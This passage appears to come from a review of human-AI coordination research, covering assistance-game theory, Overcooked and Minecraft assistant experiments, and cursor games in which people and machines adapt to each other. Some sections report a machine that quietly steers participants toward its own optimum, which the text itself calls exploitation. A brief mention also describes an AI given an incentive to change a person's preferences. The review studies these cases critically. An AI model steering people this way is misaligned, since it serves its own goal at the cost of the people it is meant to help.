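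Suppose two players could efficiently learn to earn 70% of the best possible reward in every game. A researcher could then turn any coverage problem into a game, let the players practise on random moods, and check how much their menus cover. A menu that covered well over 63% would prove that k sets can cover everything in that problem. Because the moods are random, the test might miss some problems where this is true, but it would never give a false positive. RP, the class of problems that efficient random algorithms can solve with errors of only this kind, would then equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers think the two classes are not equal.

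This limit applies to efficient algorithms in the hardest large games. A game with two bells and three dishes has only nine possible menus, so anyone can try them all and find the best one.

The 63% guarantee is also not always impressive. If one dish suited a person 70% of the time, an assistant would beat the guarantee by always cooking that dish and ignoring the bells.

### Goals that react to past play

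The theorem also requires that past play not affect the goals. Suppose there are three goals and two signals, and the assistant has to name the goal. Whatever sequence of goals occurs, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time, because it can leave out the rarest goal. But an opponent who sees all past play and chooses the next goal can limit the players to being right half the time.

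The opponent succeeds because each player picks a policy without knowing the other's current choice. To convey a goal more than half the time, the players need a signal that the assistant reads as that goal more than half the time. Two signals can do this for at most two goals, so the opponent picks the third. The players lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. If they only have to earn 63% of the benchmark, the same argument requires at least five goals, and the loss is smaller.

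The theorem offers no guarantee when a person's goals depend on what the assistant has done before. This is often true of real people, even though they don't choose their goals to defeat an assistant. The theorem's benchmark also scores each round by the preferences the person has in that round. In Carroll and colleagues' example, this scoring gave the AI a reason to convert Bob.

### What the human has to do

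The theorem requires the human to know what every pair of actions would earn under every goal, which means knowing everything the assistant can do. The planner keeps a number for each pair, so with 20 actions each, the human has 400 numbers to update as the game goes on, which is easy for a computer but not for a person. Someone could have a program do it, but the program would need to know their goals, and they could then give those goals directly to the assistant.

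The human must also ignore what the assistant does, because the planner uses only past goals. If the assistant already treats the left block as a sign for wood and the human's plan uses it for stone, the human keeps following the plan until the assistant adjusts. Both players update their policies, but only the assistant learns from the other, so the human counts as fixed under the definition in the opening section.

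Part of the guarantee holds even for people who don't run the planner, since the assistant can track anyone whose policy changes rarely. But the policy it tracks may be a poor one. If someone always lays the left block first in the roof game, for example, the assistant's tracking regret is close to zero, but the pair earns only half of what it could.

### Partners who learn in ordinary ways

Much simpler learners often do quite well together. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyse two players who choose each option with a probability proportional to its past success. Earlier work had shown that such players eventually reach a perfect code when there are two equally likely goals and two signals, as in the roof game. With more goals and signals, their expected reward still tends to rise and eventually levels off, but they may end up with a bad code.

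For example, with five goals and five signals, the players might use two signals for one goal and a single signal for two others, and be right 80% of the time. In the worst code that can last, four signals all stand for one goal and the fifth stands for the other four goals. The players are right only 40% of the time, well below 63%. Hu and colleagues prove that every code of this general kind has some chance of becoming permanent.

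Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no algorithm can make up for the behavior of every possible partner. For example, suppose an assistant can arrange a shared workspace in one of two ways, and half of all users expect each arrangement. Users who get the arrangement they expect earn 2 points per round with the assistant. After a single mismatch, they work alone forever and earn 1 point per round. The assistant loses half of the users on its first move, so the average is 1.5 points per round.

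Such unforgiving users may be rare, but the result also holds for partners who always adapt eventually if the assistant sticks to one strategy. These partners can take longer and longer to adapt, so the assistant never finds out which strategy would have worked best. Even simple learners can slow down in this way. After 1,000 rounds of one strategy, someone who responds to the assistant's average behaviour over all past rounds may need another 1,000 rounds to adjust to a new one.

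Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that people adapt sensibly towards the shared goal, for instance by assuming that their partner reasons one level less deeply than they do. Biswas and colleagues build their training method on this idea. They first train simulated humans to adapt to several fixed partners, then freeze those humans' learned rules and train the assistant to work with them. Each side learns only while its partner's rules are fixed, so the two can't invent a private code together. The assistant learns how partners respond to it only from simulated humans, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt by other processes.

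## Experiments with people who adapt to machines

Most of the results so far come from proofs or from simulated humans, who adapt only as programmed. Real people adjust to a machine in ways nobody specified, which can make up for the machine's poor design or let a machine with its own goals steer them.

### Kitchen partners trained without people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The kitchens are laid out awkwardly, so the cooks have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

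Many of the best game-playing agents at the time had learned by self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. An agent in a competitive game can fairly safely plan for a perfect opponent, because the opponent's mistakes can only help it, but planning for a perfect partner in a cooperative game can lower the score. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses the path that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and the pair earns 1.

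For comparison, they trained an agent to cook with a model of people that stayed fixed while the agent learned. To build the model, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network on half of the games to predict a person's next move. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for the human in simulated tests.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the simulated human. The agent trained on the human model did much better with the simulated human, even though the two were built from different games. Exact planning was more sensitive to errors in the human model. A planner that knew precisely how the simulated human would act did well, but one that relied on the human model got stuck in loops when it cooked with the simulated human.

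Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained on the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and an agent trained with a varied population of other agents (p < 0.01). It outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation.

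Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one kitchen, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved aside, which the simulated human couldn't do. A test with adaptable people can therefore make a poorly designed partner look better than it is.

The agent trained on the human model couldn't learn to use this ability. The human in its training never adapted, so training gave it no incentive to try a routine that would confuse people at first but help once they had learned it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) had earlier allowed for such choices. In its model, people start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and partly adapt as they watch it, so the robot can decide when to show them what it can do.

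### Planning around a predicted builder

The Minecraft assistant faces a much harder problem than the kitchen agents, because it doesn't know the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained it with PPO, a common trial-and-error method also used to train the kitchen agents, but it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, and much of its reward depended on what the human did, so it was hard to tell which of its own actions had helped.

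Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero needs to know the score and the next position after every move. An assistant knows neither, since the score depends on the hidden plan and the next position depends on the person. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from the history of play, and uses the predictions to plan:

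1. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the resulting grid and estimates the reward for both actions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it hasn't simulated before, where the network estimates the value of the rest of the game.
5. After many such simulations, it favours the actions that it tried most often, which tend to be the ones with the best results.

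The estimated reward is an average over the houses the person might want:

estimated reward = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) · P(θ | history)

With more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, no computer could add up this sum directly. But each block scores separately, so the network only needs a probability for each of the ten block types at each of the grid's 1,100 positions. If it gives a 70% chance that stone belongs in an empty position, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance is below 50%, the assistant would expect to lose points by placing it.

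The table shows averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistant hadn't seen in training. The "human" here is a fixed imitation model, and its actions are placing and breaking blocks.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best of several versions | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

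With AssistanceZero, the human model did 21% less work and more of the house got built. The trained network did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the planning simulations and let it act directly, because it had already learned from them during training.

### Which model of the builder to use

An assistant that suits one imitation model may not suit people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recordings of five people building houses. In half of the recordings the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

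Two of the models were agents that had learned to build for reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann-rational human assumed in much of the theory. Three were imitation models trained on different parts of the recordings. The last three combined imitation with planning to choose moves that were both typical of people and likely to make progress. The table shows four of the eight models. The prediction error measures how improbable the moves of people building alone were under each model, so lower is better.

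| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-like reward learner | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward learners built far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell well behind real builders. Adding planning made the individual predictions slightly worse but the overall pace much more realistic.

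Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant for each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained for the models that combined imitation and planning did best overall, and those trained for the reward learners did worst. At least in this game, recording a few people worked better than assuming that people are nearly rational.

### Sixteen people and a house each

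For the test with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained to help a simulated builder that combined imitation and planning. They compared it with a second assistant, which first learned to predict the moves of simulated builders without seeing their plans, then practised copying the experienced helper. This second assistant resembles a chatbot after the first stages of training, before any reinforcement learning from ratings. The simulated builder needed 245 actions to build a house alone, 179 with the first assistant and 241 with the second.

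Sixteen people took part. Each received a different house from the test set and built it five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varied order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. Nobody told them which helper they had. Their average ratings for helpfulness, out of 5, were:

| Helper | Rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| imitation assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
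| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Several were impressed that it learned from corrections.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can help real ones, but the sample was small and the study didn't compare the assistant with one trained by RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually compares single responses, and a person can hardly judge whether one step to the left was helpful. The study also provides little evidence about adaptation. Each participant built with the assistant only once, and the researchers varied the order of conditions to cancel out what people learned from repeating the same house. They didn't measure whether anyone learned to use the assistant better.

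### What the model of the builder leaves out

The formal version of the game gives the human a policy π(a | s, θ), which depends only on the current state and the goal, so the modeled human has no memory. Suppose a builder notices that the assistant reliably digs out foundations and from then on leaves that job to it. The builder could act differently after this discovery even with the same blocks and the same plan, and a policy of this form can't represent that change.

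Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 theory for the claim that an optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. But in that theory, the policy also depends on the assistant's current belief, because without it a person can't tell which parts of the plan the assistant has already understood.

In practice they did use models with memory, because these predicted people better. Removing memory from the best imitation model raised its prediction error from 1.89 to 2.13 for people building alone, and from 1.99 to 2.12 for people with a helper. Memory also lets a single model imitate people of different skill levels, since the model can infer from the first few moves whether a builder is a novice.

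A model with memory could in principle represent how people learn about their assistant, but only if its training data showed them doing so. Here the data included nine games with a helper, always the same skilled human. The model may have captured how people respond to that helper, but it couldn't capture how they would come to rely on, or work around, an AI that didn't exist when the researchers recorded the games.

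### How fast the machine adapts

Another group of experiments studied adaptation directly, in games simple enough for researchers to calculate every outcome in advance. Chasnov and colleagues asked people to move a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's position h and on a hidden number m that a machine controlled. Each player had a cost to minimise:

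human's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

These costs partly conflict, so this is not an assistance game. Chasnov and colleagues chose the numbers to make each kind of equilibrium fall in a different place, which let them tell from people's movements which one had occurred. They ran three experiments, with 20 people in each. The costs in this table follow from the formulas:

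| Outcome | Position (h, m) | Human's cost | Machine's cost | Machine's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 | stay still or adapt very slowly |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leading | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 | adapt at once |
| consistent conjectures | (0.28, 0.37) | 0.060 | 0.043 | estimate how people react, then best-respond |
| machine's optimum | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 | adjust its policy to lower its own cost |
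| human's optimum | (0.1, 0.7) | 0 | 0.185 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly nudged m in the direction that lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. The machine's best response to any h is m = h. At the slowest setting, m didn't change, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, the machine matched h immediately, and people settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium, where their cost was 44% lower than at the Nash equilibrium and the machine's was the same.

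The difference comes from what people can discover by moving the cursor. If the machine stays still, they see only the direct effect of a move. If it responds at once, they also see the effect of its response, so they can find the best position without understanding the machine.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in games where one or both players controlled two numbers, with 30 people in each version. Instead of only their current cost, some participants saw a small map of the costs at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. This shifted people towards the Nash equilibrium.

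A calculation with Chasnov and colleagues' costs shows how such a map can mislead. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the person's cost is 0.080. A map would show that moving left to about −0.07 cuts it to 0.044, but a fast machine responds to the move, and the cost rises to 0.108. The map describes the present accurately but gives the wrong outcome for the move because it leaves out the machine's response. A designer who wants to help people adapt to a responsive assistant may need to show them how it will react as well as the current situation.

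### Steering people to the machine's optimum

In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine made small changes to its policy to measure how people reacted, then chose its best response to the reaction it expected. This gave people more influence. In theory, the machine ends up moving about 1.35 units for every unit the person moves, which lowers the person's cost and raises the machine's. The players' policies shifted in the predicted direction, although the change in their positions wasn't statistically significant.

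The third experiment tested whether the machine could bring about the outcome that was best for it. It used the policy m = L × h, where L is how much of the person's movement it copies. In each of ten rounds, it tried two slightly different values of L for 20 seconds each, then moved L toward the value that gave it the lower cost. It never estimated what the person wanted.

The formula for the human's cost shows why this works. Near h = 0, each unit the person moves right directly raises their cost by 2/15, but each unit the machine moves right with them lowers it by 22/75. If the machine copies the whole movement (L = 1), the reduction is larger than the increase, and the person moves to 0.2. If it copies only 5/11 of the movement, the two effects cancel, since 5/11 × 22/75 = 2/15. The person then does best by staying at 0, where the machine's cost is lowest.

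People moved towards that point, and by the last round the machine's cost was not significantly different from its minimum of zero. The participants chose well throughout, given how the machine responded to them, but the machine had set its responses so that their best choice suited its own goal.

This meets the definition of exploitation from the earlier section. If the machine had stayed at 0.7, people would have moved to 0.1 and had a loss of zero. With the machine's preferred policy, their loss was 0.096. This was still lower than the 0.144 they would have had at the Nash equilibrium, so someone who compared the steering machine with one fixed at its Nash equilibrium action could reasonably have been pleased with it.

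The experiment shows that adapting to a machine doesn't by itself protect people from it, but not how easily a machine could gain an advantage over people outside the laboratory. Participants saw one bar for about ten minutes and couldn't see the machine's moves or its goal. Chasnov and colleagues note that people who reasoned about the machine's policy could reduce its advantage, though the machine could then reason one level further.

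### Finding the human's optimum without a reward model

The same kind of probing can serve a shared goal. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, gave both players the same cost, ½h² + ½m², and let only the human see it. This has the basic structure of an assistance game, although the machine doesn't infer a reward function. In the simplest version, it keeps a guess for the best value of each number and runs two ten-second trials per round:

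1. It holds m at its current guess and records where the person settles. This becomes its next guess for h.
2. It starts again from its old guesses, but now moves m by the same amount as the person moves h. It records where m ends up, which becomes its next guess for m.

Suppose the machine's guess for h is already right, at 0, but its guess for m is 0.6. In the second trial, the person finds that moving left also lowers m. Their cost is lowest at h = −0.3, where m has dropped to 0.3, so the machine's new guess for m is 0.3. The error halves in every round. The person corrects the machine by minimizing their own cost under its current policy, without trying to teach it.

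Isa, Ratliff and Burden tested 80 people in this version and 60 more in versions where one or both players controlled two numbers. Within ten rounds, the machine's guesses consistently approached the true optimum, closely matching the simulations. The method also relies on a modest model of the human, in which people find their best response to whatever policy the machine tries.

That assumption was easier to satisfy here because the cost was a circle on a screen. Isa and colleagues acknowledge that prescribing the cost is a key limitation, and suggest trying the method on walking aids, where researchers can measure the energy people use. The method also requires people to experience the result of a policy within seconds, so someone choosing a career or a house couldn't give the machine enough trials.

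Machines can also estimate a person's cost function directly while physically helping them. In an experiment reported in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), a robot assisted the wrist movements of 20 people in two-minute trials that alternated with trials without help. For a representative participant, the robot's estimate settled after about 20 seconds.

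### A "co-alignment" result without people

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, argue that alignment should be mutual, with people and AI systems adapting to each other. In their task, an AI agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid with obstacles but can see only the squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map and guides it with short messages. Li and Song report that a pair using their method reached its destination 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for a pair in which only the AI adapted.

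The partner was a neural network rather than a person, and Li and Song acknowledge this limitation. The network sometimes garbled its messages and occasionally changed which ones it used. Their training method adjusts both networks to earn more reward together, while limiting how far each can drift from its starting policy. The self-play agents in Overcooked also learned by training together, and Li and Song's experiment didn't test whether their agent would do better with people.

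The comparison also changes several things at once, because the baseline keeps the simulated human fixed and removes the parts of the system that develop a shared code, translate between the two networks' internal representations and offer guidance. Any of these changes could account for the 15-point difference. The reported 230% improvement in "mutual adaptation" means even less, because a partner that isn't allowed to adapt is bound to score badly on that measure.

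The paper's own follow-up tests raise a further problem. Li and Song ran 15 variants of their system, most of which changed a single setting, and these succeeded only 3% to 16% of the time, far below the 70.3% baseline. The paper describes the conditions as the same as in the main experiment and doesn't explain the gap. It also describes 500 test episodes for each variant, but the success rates are all multiples of 1/32, which 500 episodes couldn't produce. The headline result isn't evidence about people, because the partners were simulated, and until someone resolves these discrepancies it is weak evidence even about simulated partners.

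### Human models that go out of date

People may keep what they learn from a machine after it is gone. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) compared all-human populations with populations whose first generation of learners learned from machine players. In that generation, the odds that a person made the move a machine would make were about three times as high in the populations that had machine players. Three generations later, the odds were still almost twice as high.

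An assistant's human model can therefore be accurate when designers build it and wrong a few years later, partly because of the assistants people have used since. Carroll and colleagues proposed periodically recording people with the current version of an agent and retraining the human model on the new recordings. They also suggested learning several human models and having the agent work out during play which one fits its partner best.

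The problem would also arise in Laidlaw and colleagues' plan to train chatbots with a simulated user, which they suggest could learn from real conversations. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to write a program that passes a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear and to look for bugs the user would never notice. But the available conversations come from people who had adapted to earlier chatbots. Someone who has learned that a chatbot seldom asks questions may put everything into one long request, and a simulated user trained on such requests would give the new assistant little practice in asking.
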